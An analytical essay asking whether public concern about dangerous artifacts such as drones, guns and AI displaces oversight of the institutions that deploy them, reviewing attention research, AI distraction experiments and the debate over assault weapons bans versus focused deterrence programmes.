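# Dangerous artifacts and deployment decisions: does concern about guns, drones, encryption and AI displace oversight of the institutions that use them?

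## The claim and four ways to test it

People who argue about dangerous technology usually focus on an object, such as a rifle, a drone, an encryption scheme or an AI model. In several of these debates, critics say the object draws concern that should be directed at the people who decide how to use it, and that the institution in charge receives less scrutiny as a result.

American drone strikes are one example. In early 2013 a leaked US government memo set out rules for the targeted killing of individual suspected terrorists. The writer Kelsey Atherton, in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Droning On About Drones* (2013), pointed out that the memo "hardly mentions drones" and lists them only as one possible tool, alongside smart bombs. Yet "drones" had become everyday shorthand for the whole policy. The law professor Rosa Brooks made a similar distinction in *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance*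 (2013), arguing that the way the United States has used drones raises grave issues, though drones themselves raise few new ones. A campaign that grounded every armed drone could leave the targeted killing policy unchanged.

In *Drone ‘Wars’?*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter went further, arguing that the more campaigners condemned "drone wars", the easier it was for the Obama administration to justify itself, because accusing officials of breaking the laws of war partly concedes that there is a war. This is a causal claim, and showing that people talk about drones a lot is not enough to establish it.

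### Terms

An *artifact* is the object or system under debate. A *deployment decision* is a choice by a person or body about whether, where, on whom and under what checks to use it. The *deploying institution* is the body that makes those choices, such as an army, a police force, a ministry or a company. *Crowding out* happens when attention to the artifact causes deployment decisions to get less scrutiny than they otherwise would.

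*It's Not About the Drones*, a 2010 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money about the drone dispute, illustrates deployment decisions with three questions. May a government use any weapon in a way that puts more civilians at risk than it would accept among its own troops? May it summarily execute people it has linked to criminal organizations, even if they are not fighting? Should it hand lethal force from the military to civilian agencies? The answers do not depend on whether the aircraft has a pilot.

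Most such decisions are standing policies. In *Winning the Battle, Losing the War*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins observes that institutions rarely decide about a technology one use at a time, and that using a tool can be a bad policy even if each use goes well. For instance, a drone strike may kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, while a long campaign of strikes causes enough resentment to prolong the war and kill more civilians in total. Jenkins raises this as a worry and gives no casualty data to settle it. Even a thorough inquiry into one strike may therefore leave the policy unexamined.

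### Three complaints that sound alike

A critic who says "it's not about the drones" might mean that the artifact gets more attention than it deserves. This claim, which we can call disproportion, is a judgement about what merits attention, and it can be correct even when the institution using the artifact gets enough scrutiny.

Or the critic might mean that people blame the artifact for harm that a decision caused. A competent investigator can often determine whether this misattribution occurred in a single event. It too can coexist with strong oversight. Newspapers may blame a machine for a death while an inspector investigates the chain of command without interference.

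Displacement is the complaint that attention to the artifact *weakens* oversight of the people who use it. It is much harder to show because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Let S₁ be the scrutiny that an institution's decisions received while the argument over the artifact was intense, and S₀ the scrutiny they would have received if that argument had been subdued. Displacement means that S₁ is smaller than S₀. S₀ has to be estimated from an earlier period, a similar institution whose tools frighten nobody, or a document showing that an inquiry was considered and then dropped. A critic who shows only that S₁ is low has shown that oversight is poor, which most people in these debates already believed, but not that the argument over the artifact weakened it.

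Writers on AI tend not to separate these complaints. In *Kill Chain* (2026), Kevin Baker borrows the scholar Morgan Ames's idea of a charismatic technology, one that draws "attention, resources, and attribution" away from everything else in its system. The loss of attribution is misattribution, while the loss of attention may be no more than disproportion. Only the loss of resources comes close to displacement, and only if they would otherwise have funded scrutiny of an institution.

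These writers also disagree about who is responsible. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses large AI firms of flooding the debate with possible future risks, much as cigarette makers met bad news by calling for more research. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describe "decoys" that create an illusion of accountability regardless of who builds them. Baker thinks critics of AI are as badly afflicted as its boosters. So displacement can happen without anyone planning it, and evidence that a company would gain from a distraction does not show that the distraction worked.

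### The four tests

The attention test is whether attention to the institution fell, or stayed lower than it would have been, because attention to the artifact rose. The best evidence would be a drop in news stories, parliamentary questions or donations concerning the institution, relative to a comparable one, after something unrelated to its conduct, such as a film or product launch, sharply raised concern about the artifact. A case fails the test if attention to the institution rose because of the argument over the artifact, or was just as low before anybody had heard of the artifact. A rise in both is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, since one scandal can raise both, and attention to the institution might have been higher still without the concern about the artifact.

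Shares of coverage are a misleading measure of displacement. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles on a weapon and ten on the army that uses it, and a year later runs a hundred on the weapon and twenty on the army. The army's share has dropped from a half to a sixth, even though the number of articles about it has doubled.

The attribution test is whether people blamed the artifact for a harm whose main cause was a decision. Most disasters have several causes, so one way to identify the main one is to imagine changing the tool and the decision one at a time. A case passes if the harm would still have happened with a different tool but not with a different decision, and public accounts nevertheless blamed the tool. It fails if another tool would have done much less damage, or if the public blamed the institution all along. Early answers can change. After the US strike on a school in Minab,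 Iran, in February 2026, Baker blamed an outdated military database and the targeting bureaucracy, while others argued about the AI model Claude. Six months later, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators counted overreliance on AI among several causes.

The oversight test is whether the focus on the artifact blocked, delayed or weakened inquiries, laws or budgets aimed at the institution deploying it. The evidence is mostly documentary. Records might show that a committee dropped a bill on police powers and took up one on police equipment, that overseers called off an audit after an agency gave up a device, or that a minister cited a new technical standard as the reason no further review was necessary. A case fails the test if the inquiry went ahead at full strength, or if something unrelated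 stopped it, such as an election or a court ruling.

The substitution test is whether the institution would carry on the same practice by other means if someone took the artifact away. A case clearly passes if the practice continues unchanged after a ban, or if the institution has a record of doing the same thing with other tools. It fails if the practice stops. Cases in between are harder to judge. *Cross-Border Targeted Killings* (Brooks, 2015) describes a secret American war waged mostly by drone but also through special operations raids, so the practice does not strictly need drones, though it might shrink a great deal without them. A fair verdict has to count scale as part of "the same practice".

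The claim depends mainly on the oversight test. The attention test provides evidence of how any loss of oversight came about. If a case passes the attention test but fails the oversight test, inspectors kept watching the institution while public attention was elsewhere, which falls well short of displacement. The attribution and substitution tests help show whether the institution was the right target.

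### Other explanations for weak oversight

Attention to an artifact may *bring* scrutiny of its users. In that case S₁ is larger than S₀, and attention and scrutiny are complements in the economist's sense, like goods that people buy together. A frightening object gives reporters a story and legislators a reason to hold a hearing. In April 2013 a US Senate subcommittee took testimony on what *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing* (Brooks 2013) calls "drone wars and targeted killing policy", so the object and the policy were on the same agenda. Anyone who believes in displacement has to answer whether senators would have held that hearing about a killing program that used only rifles.

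Institutions may also escape scrutiny because they keep secrets, have powerful friends and receive deference from courts, whatever people are arguing about. In that case, S₁ and S₀ are both low and about equal. In *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance*, Brooks notes that American targeting decisions rest largely on classified intelligence, so almost nobody outside a small group in the executive branch can judge who counts as a combatant. Redirecting public concern would not fix that on its own. We can test this explanation by comparing drone strikes with a similar practice that involves no famous device, such as special operations raids. If the raids get as little oversight, secrecy is the better explanation.

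Alternatively, the artifact may be the main cause of harm, in which case attention to it is justified. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that guns make killing much more likely and that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner gives the atom bomb as the clearest example of an object that determines how its owner must organize, because any state that has one, democratic or not, needs a rigid and closed chain of command to manage it. People who worry about that chain of command therefore have good reason to worry about the bomb.

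### Whether tools are neutral

These disputes reflect an older one in philosophy about whether technology itself can be good or bad. One side, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, holds that only its uses can be. Gun owners' organizations in the United States made this view famous with the slogan "Guns don't kill people; people kill people." Explicit defenses of it are rare, as Heyndels (2023) notes, and the clear exception is Joseph Pitt, who used the slogan as the title of a 2014 paper.

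In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt as arguing that if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artifacts, and that they cannot. Pitt's example is the drawing of a highway overpass, which has numbers for the bridge's height and other features. He asks which of these numbers is the value. For Pitt, a value is something a person endorses and acts on, so it is hard to see how concrete could have one.

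The overpass example comes from Winner, whose essay was first published in 1980. Winner reports that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, ordered some two hundred bridges on Long Island built so low that twelve-foot-tall buses could not pass under them. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly traveled by bus, therefore had trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach. Historians dispute the story, as Miller acknowledges, but if true, it rebuts Pitt's claim. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Miller adds that values in objects often take effect *because* people don't notice them. A law openly excluding bus passengers would probably have met opposition.

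Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm, though. In the 1960s California tomato growers began using a mechanical harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600 by 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the developers of a plot. Lawyers for farm workers nevertheless sued the University of California over the public money it had spent on such machines, so the dispute over the harvester led to scrutiny of the institution behind it.

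Winner accepts that the social system around a technology is often what matters, and he calls this view a needed corrective. But taken literally, he says, it would mean that technical things do not matter at all. His example of Moses's bridges also blurs the distinction between artifacts and deployment decisions. If Moses did what Winner says, he decided who could use the parkway when he chose the height of the bridges, so officials did not have to turn buses away. Examining hardware is therefore a way to oversee its builder when the builder has used the design to enforce a policy.

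The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both sides of the gun argument in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and a later book chapter, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*. In his example, an angry man who lacks the strength to hurt someone picks up a gun. He may then do what he first intended, or he may find that he now wants to kill. Latour says the actor is now a new combination, a "citizen-gun", rather than the man or the gun alone, and its parts must share responsibility. Experience with guns varies more than this suggests. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service and thought of it as a heavy broomstick, whereas Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. The two had guns in very different settings, which is some reason to examine the setting.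 Latour's own reasoning leads there too. He writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", because he thinks a whole association of people and equipment does the flying.

The displacement claim is about where scrutiny goes, so a person can accept it without accepting Pitt's view that objects are value-neutral. Brooks jokes that "drones don't kill people, people kill people", then argues a few pages later that cheap drones, which put no American crew at risk, lower officials' threshold for using force. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), holds that the moral rules for targeted killing stay the same whatever the weapon, but that governments are tempted to relax them because drones are easy to use. In both accounts the drone changes what the institution does, so it is not a neutral tool, and the institution's decisions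 still need oversight, arguably more than before.

Conversely, if tools were neutral, the displacement claim could still be false, because everyone might already be scrutinizing the users. People can use either philosophical position as an excuse. A writer for The Society Pages (2012) complained that "technology is neutral" and "guns don't kill people" are attempts to deflect accountability. Pitt, according to the book review *Are We Thinking About Technology?*, suspected that people surround technology with mysticism partly to escape responsibility for their own actions.

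## What studies of attention show about one concern displacing another

Political scientists, psychologists and communication researchers have tried to measure whether concern about one problem reduces concern about another. Most of their evidence comes from climate change, the economy and disasters, with a little from AI. The results depend heavily on what they measured. People can usually start worrying about a new threat without worrying less about an old one, but newspapers and newscasts have limited room, so a new story often pushes out an old one.

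### Warnings of AI catastrophe

Critics of AI companies often say that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

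In the first experiment, in February 2024, researchers asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then realized that the answers might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. So in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK two separate questions, about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

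The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading the existential risk headlines, compared with the control group. The P values are adjusted because, with many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
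| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

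The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm but did not, on the whole, make them take immediate harms less seriously. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are increases, though only one of those is statistically significant after adjustment. In the third experiment, every group still rated immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The difference did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, that experiment was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about each kind of risk instead of one chosen at random. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks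 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The design would have missed some kinds of distraction. Participants rated each risk separately, so nobody had to lower one rating to raise another. The headlines also did not replace other news, whereas an editor may drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction. And five headlines in one sitting are far less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policies, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

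More importantly, both sets of risks were about AI. The experiments therefore suggest that one worry about an artifact does not displace another worry about the same artifact, but they did not test whether such worries displace scrutiny of the institutions that use it. Researchers could test that by showing people headlines about dangerous AI and then asking whether they want an inquiry into, say, a police force that uses it.

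### Worry and attention

An older hypothesis in psychology, Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry," predicts that Hoes and Gilardi should have found distraction. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about existing threats when a new one appears. The hypothesis had some early support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of this research, cites studies suggesting that economic recession reduced concern about climate change in the UK and the US.

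COVID-19 was a much harder test, since it gave almost everybody something new to worry about at once. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In a direct comparison, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

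What people talked about changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that the number of tweets about climate change also fell, even though more people were using Twitter each day.

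Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber co-wrote the paper, which is some of the best evidence against her own hypothesis. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and reported that worry about climate change and terrorism rose with COVID-19 cases.

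Some evidence does seem to support a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examined nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. The tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, most clearly in 2020, even after the analysis accounted for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the presidential election. But different people may have been tweeting about climate change during the pandemic, whereas Evensen and colleagues questioned the same people twice. People may also stay worried but stop mentioning it.

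Stable public concern about an institution is weak evidence that attention has not shifted away from it. People might distrust an army or a police force as much as ever but talk about it less once a frightening device appears, and politicians may then not notice their distrust.

Support for policy may also be less stable than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a survey experiment in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about climate alone. But in another experiment, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

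### Competition for space in the news

Some researchers think attention to public issues is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain only if another loses. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, points out that a typical *New York Times* front page had about eight stories and a network newscast twelve to fifteen, and that audiences have limited time and mental capacity as well. Zhu expressed the idea as an equation:

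ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

Here P is the share of the public most concerned about the main issue, ΔP is the change in that share, and M is news coverage of the issue. For each competing issue, Q is the share of the public most concerned about it and N is its news coverage. The right-hand side uses values from the previous period, and the model adds up the terms over all competing issues. The first part represents people whose main concern shifts from a competing issue to the main issue because of the main issue's coverage, and the second represents people whose main concern shifts the other way. The constants b and c measure the strength of these effects.

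Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991, using sixteen polls, the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news on three networks. News about the deficit shifted public concern from the war to the deficit, especially around the government shutdown of October 1990, and news about the war had the opposite effect at about equal strength (0.53 and 0.47). But coverage of the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about what either would do to the economy. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as fitting the zero-sum theory, but two of those four were not statistically significant.

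The poll question also made competition between issues more likely to appear in the results. It allowed only one answer, the most important problem facing the country, so a person who answered "the war" could not count as worried about the deficit, even if they were. Zhu's defense is that people name no more than four or five problems on average, even when researchers let them name as many as they like. That is fair, but a list of four or five has room for both a weapon and the army that uses it.

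The recession result fits a wider pattern: related problems tend to gain attention together, while unrelated ones compete. On the main news program of Swedish public television between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental problem coincided with more coverage of others. Environmental news as a whole tends to shrink when it competes with international crises or economic upheavals. Sisco and colleagues found that during the pandemic, attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy. If dangerous technologies follow this pattern, concern about a device should usually increase scrutiny of the institution that uses it, because the two are closely related.

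The sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* suggests that one concern does not always displace another. The ferry capsized on April 16, 2014, and more than 300 people died, most of them high school students. Many Koreans blamed President Park Geun-hye's government for a failed rescue. Attention then turned to the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, who became the target of a nationwide manhunt, but opposition politicians suspected the government of using him as a scapegoat.

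Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, counted references to the government and to Yu in coverage of the disaster over the next 122 days. On days when coverage of Yu was one standard deviation higher, coverage of the government was 0.29 standard deviations lower, after allowing for the day of the week and longer trends. The president was conservative, and conservative newspapers mentioned the government in a smaller share of their *Sewol* articles. But the trade-off was at least as strong in the two liberal papers (−0.42 and −0.38) as in the two conservative ones (−0.28 and −0.37). It also appeared on Twitter (−0.36) and in blogs (−0.25), where space is not limited.

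Of these studies, this one is closest to the displacement claim, because the party that lost attention was an institution whose decisions people wanted to examine. But it shows only a correlation. Coverage of Yu jumped when he was found dead, so a stronger test would compare coverage of the government just before and just after that discovery. Jang and Park's hypothesis was about the number of articles each day, but their graph of the trends shows proportions. If their calculations used proportions too, the government's share of coverage may have fallen without any drop in the number of stories about it.

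The ferry case also doesn't test concern about an artifact, because Yu ran a business and investigating him was a way of scrutinizing decisions. Perhaps two targets can compete when people see them as rival answers to who is to blame, even though both are part of the same events. A device and its user might compete in the same way when a machine is involved in a death.

### Remedies and blame

Displacement could also happen later, when people choose what to do about a problem. An easy remedy may satisfy them and reduce their support for a more demanding one. Experiments on climate policy have produced this effect. When respondents were asked only whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton, 70% supported it. When they could also choose a "nudge" that signed households up for renewable energy by default, support for the tax fell to 55%, although they were free to choose both.

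A repeat of that experiment found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which chance might explain. But in a version that emphasized the tax's costs, support fell from 45% to 26%. A nudge toward saving for retirement had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs with influence over policy, reacted similarly.

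A ban on a device might work like the green energy nudge. Such a ban is an *artifact-level rule*, which governs what people may make, sell or possess, or what properties an artifact must have. A *deployment-level rule* governs who may use the artifact, for what, and with what checks and liability. If legislators and voters feel that an artifact-level rule has dealt with the problem, they may stop asking for a deployment-level one. This could happen even if Hoes and Gilardi are completely right about worry, because remedies for the same problem can replace each other even though related worries often strengthen each other.

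The climate experiments also suggest a way to avoid this displacement. When respondents learned how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge barely changed. Campaigners for a ban might likewise do less damage to other reforms if they said how much of the harm the ban would leave in place. However, all of these were hypothetical choices in surveys, and legislators also face party discipline, lobbying and a legislative calendar.

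Blame may be another mechanism. Suppose two companies reject qualified women at the same rate, one because of a manager and the other because of its hiring software. People may see prejudice in the manager but not in the software, and so feel less anger at the second company, even though its executives chose the software and kept using it. Psychologists call this possibility the "algorithmic outrage deficit". It belongs under the attribution test, but would become displacement if the milder anger led to fewer lawsuits or inquiries. Counting news stories could miss this effect, since a company might get as much coverage but less blame. Jang and Park acknowledge a similar gap in their data, which record mentions of the government and of Yu without showing whether the writer blamed them.

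### Action, money and law

Concern leads to oversight only if somebody acts on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of fifteen questions, participants saw four of eighteen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. Unlike separate ratings, this method forces people to make trade-offs.

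Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The test shows which messages appeal to people but does not directly measure whether hearing one makes another less effective. It still makes one form of the distraction claim less plausible, because if warnings of extinction move so few people to act, they probably do not divert much activism from other causes. They could still divert officials, who hear them in different settings.

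Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the major public warnings about extinction in 2023. They rose in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot, and searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time. A story about one product seems to have increased interest in regulating AI generally. But Trippenbach and colleagues worry that campaigns about such harms could end in parental controls or content warnings that "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity", much as a green energy nudge can weaken support for a carbon tax.

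Grants and laws are more direct evidence about oversight than surveys are. In the spring of 2023, open letters and statements from leading researchers brought existential risk from AI into mainstream news. Groups working on AI's present harms still raised money afterwards, which might have been harder if the news had displaced concern about those harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The Distributed AI Research Institute received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

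Search data from the same period are mostly reassuring too. A simple statistical model links a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other topics show no clear effect. The model adjusts for general interest in AI, but it assumes that no other factor drives several kinds of search, and that assumption is unlikely to hold. The grant figures do not adjust even for general interest in AI. Scrutiny of present harms could have risen in 2023 by less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

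President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so concern about catastrophe had not pushed those subjects out of government policy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once argued that such concern was a distraction from present harms, but later said he had been wrong. He distinguishes a version of the argument about individual opinions from one about the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither has held up, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 order.

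The international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted the following month is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. If those bodies did the work, the summit was part of a division of labor. It would be displacement if a government then used the summit as a reason to do less about those problems.

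## Assault weapons and programmes against street violence

In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty first-graders and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Much of the public argument that followed was about the main weapon, a Bushmaster rifle of the AR-15 type. Its opponents called it an assault weapon, a loose term for semiautomatic guns (which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger) with military features such as a pistol grip or a folding stock. From 1994 to 2004 a federal law had banned the sale of many of these guns and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. President Obama proposed to bring the ban back.

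A month after the Newtown shooting, more than a dozen religious leaders met Vice President Biden, who was preparing the government's response. Lois Beckett's *How the Gun Control Debate Ignores Black Lives* (ProPublica, 2015) reconstructs the meeting. Michael McBride, a pastor from Berkeley, supported the weapons ban but also wanted $500 million over five years for programs that work with the young men most likely to shoot or be shot. In 2012, shootings like the one in Newtown had killed 90 people, while nearly 6,000 black men had been murdered with guns. McBride recalled "not a lot of appetite for that conversation" at the meeting. Obama's plan, announced a week later, included about $150 million to put police officers and psychologists in schools and nothing for the programs McBride had described. Several ministers remembered a White House staffer telling them at a second meeting that the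 country's political will was not focused on urban violence.

The year before that article, Beckett (2014), in *Why Do Democrats Keep Trying to Ban Guns That Look Scary*, had asked why politicians and the public supported a ban despite no evidence that it saved lives. Together the two articles make a good test of the displacement claim, though this case differs from drones because no single institution deploys the guns used in street shootings. Individuals decide whether to shoot, and the public bodies that can influence those decisions are police departments, the agencies that fund prevention, and the regulator that licenses gun shops. Displacement here would mean that the argument over rifles reduced the funding or scrutiny these bodies received.

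### How focused deterrence works

Relatively few people commit most of the shootings in American cities. In Oakland, California, analysts working with the police found that most homicides were driven by about 1,000 active members of a few dozen street groups, or 0.3% of the population. In any period of several months, only 50 to 100 men were at the highest risk of shooting someone or being shot. Many of their disputes began with something small, such as an insult or a dice game, and turned into long feuds because the men did not trust the police to protect them.

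In 1996 a group of Boston police officers, black ministers and academics designed a program around this pattern and called it Operation Ceasefire. Academics now call the general approach focused deterrence. Police and researchers first study recent shootings to identify the feuding groups and the men in them. They then summon some of those men to a meeting, known as a call-in, with senior police officers, clergy, social workers and former gang members. The speakers warn the men that they are at high risk of dying and offer immediate help to anyone who wants to change his life. The police also threaten to crack down on everybody in any group whose member kills someone. Afterwards, the police and social workers have to follow through on both the help and the threat.

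The police threaten whole groups because loyalty to the group sustains the feuds. The threat gives a man's friends a reason to talk him out of a shooting and gives him an excuse to back down. But threatening the group also lets police pursue people over a murder someone else committed, in neighborhoods that often have good reason to distrust the police. McBride had to overcome that distrust himself. He says that in 1999 two San Jose officers pulled him over, groped him and made him lie on the ground. So a city that adopts focused deterrence also needs to watch how its police use it.

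Average monthly youth homicides in Boston fell by 63% in the two years after its program launched. Stockton's monthly gun homicides later fell by 42% and Indianapolis's monthly homicides by 34%. Oakland relaunched its program in 2012, and its murders fell from 126 that year to 90 the next. These figures alone cannot separate the programs' effects from everything else that affects crime, which was falling in much of the country when Boston's program began.

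Comparisons with places or people outside the programs show smaller but still useful effects. *Focused deterrence strategies and crime control* reviewed 24 evaluations, none of them randomized, and found a moderate reduction in crime. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) brought the total to 50 evaluations, including nine randomized experiments. Crime fell by 23% relative to control groups across all 50, and by 16% in the randomized ones. Braga also helped evaluate the original Boston project, so he is not a detached observer, but he and his colleagues report the lower figure prominently. The effects were largest in programs against gun violence by gangs and other groups, which is what the clergy were asking for.

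Braga and colleagues describe persistent trouble in running these programs as designed and keeping them going. Boston's program collapsed in 2000 after infighting and the reassignment of the police official who led it, and homicides of young men slowly rose again. Daniel Webster, a gun violence researcher at Johns Hopkins, told ProPublica in 2015 that the research covered only short-term effects.

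### Rifles, handguns and the 1994 ban

Handguns cause far more deaths than rifles of any kind. In the FBI's breakdown of 11,717 gun murders in 2024, handguns accounted for 53%, rifles for 3% and shotguns for 1% (Gramlich, 2026, *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*). In another 42%, the gun was of another kind or the police had not stated its type. OpenCrime's *Crime and Guns* lists the counts as 6,246 deaths by handgun and 401 by rifle. If the unidentified guns were a similar mix to the identified ones, rifles would account for roughly 6% of gun murders. Assault weapons would account for less, because the rifle category also includes hunting rifles. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, cites data from ten large cities in which semiautomatic rifles made up around 7% of the guns used in crimes.

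Mass shootings are also a small share of gun homicides, however one defines them. In 2024 the FBI counted 23 deaths in what it calls active shooter incidents. The Gun Violence Archive, which includes any incident with at least four people shot, counted 510. The country had 15,364 gun homicides that year, so the share is between 0.15% and 3.3%. The rest are spread very unevenly across the population. In 2023 more black males aged 15 to 24 died in gun homicides than from the next 15 leading causes of death combined, according to MPR News (2025).

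A ban on guns used in a few percent of murders cannot reduce murders by much even if it works perfectly, and the 1994 ban did not work perfectly. It let owners keep the guns and magazines they already had. Manufacturers also sold modified, legal versions of the banned models, as Andrew Morral of the research organization RAND points out in CBS News' *What happens if assault-style weapons and high-capacity magazines are banned?* Crimes with the banned guns became less common, but at least through the late 1990s, steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline. The ban passes the substitution test because shooters carried on with other weapons.

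The criminologist Christopher Koper, who led the Justice Department's main evaluation, predicted in 2004 that the effects of renewing the ban would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". The gun lobby often quotes this line. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, quotes it along with RAND's latest conclusions. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research, drawing on 207 studies. It found the evidence on assault weapon bans inconclusive for total homicides, gun homicides and mass shootings. For bans on high-capacity magazines, it found "limited evidence" of fewer mass shootings and deaths.

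NRA-ILA takes this to mean that bans do not work, which is more than RAND concluded. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) had warned that such laws may well have effects that nobody has rigorously demonstrated. Mass shootings are rare enough that a real effect could be hard to detect.

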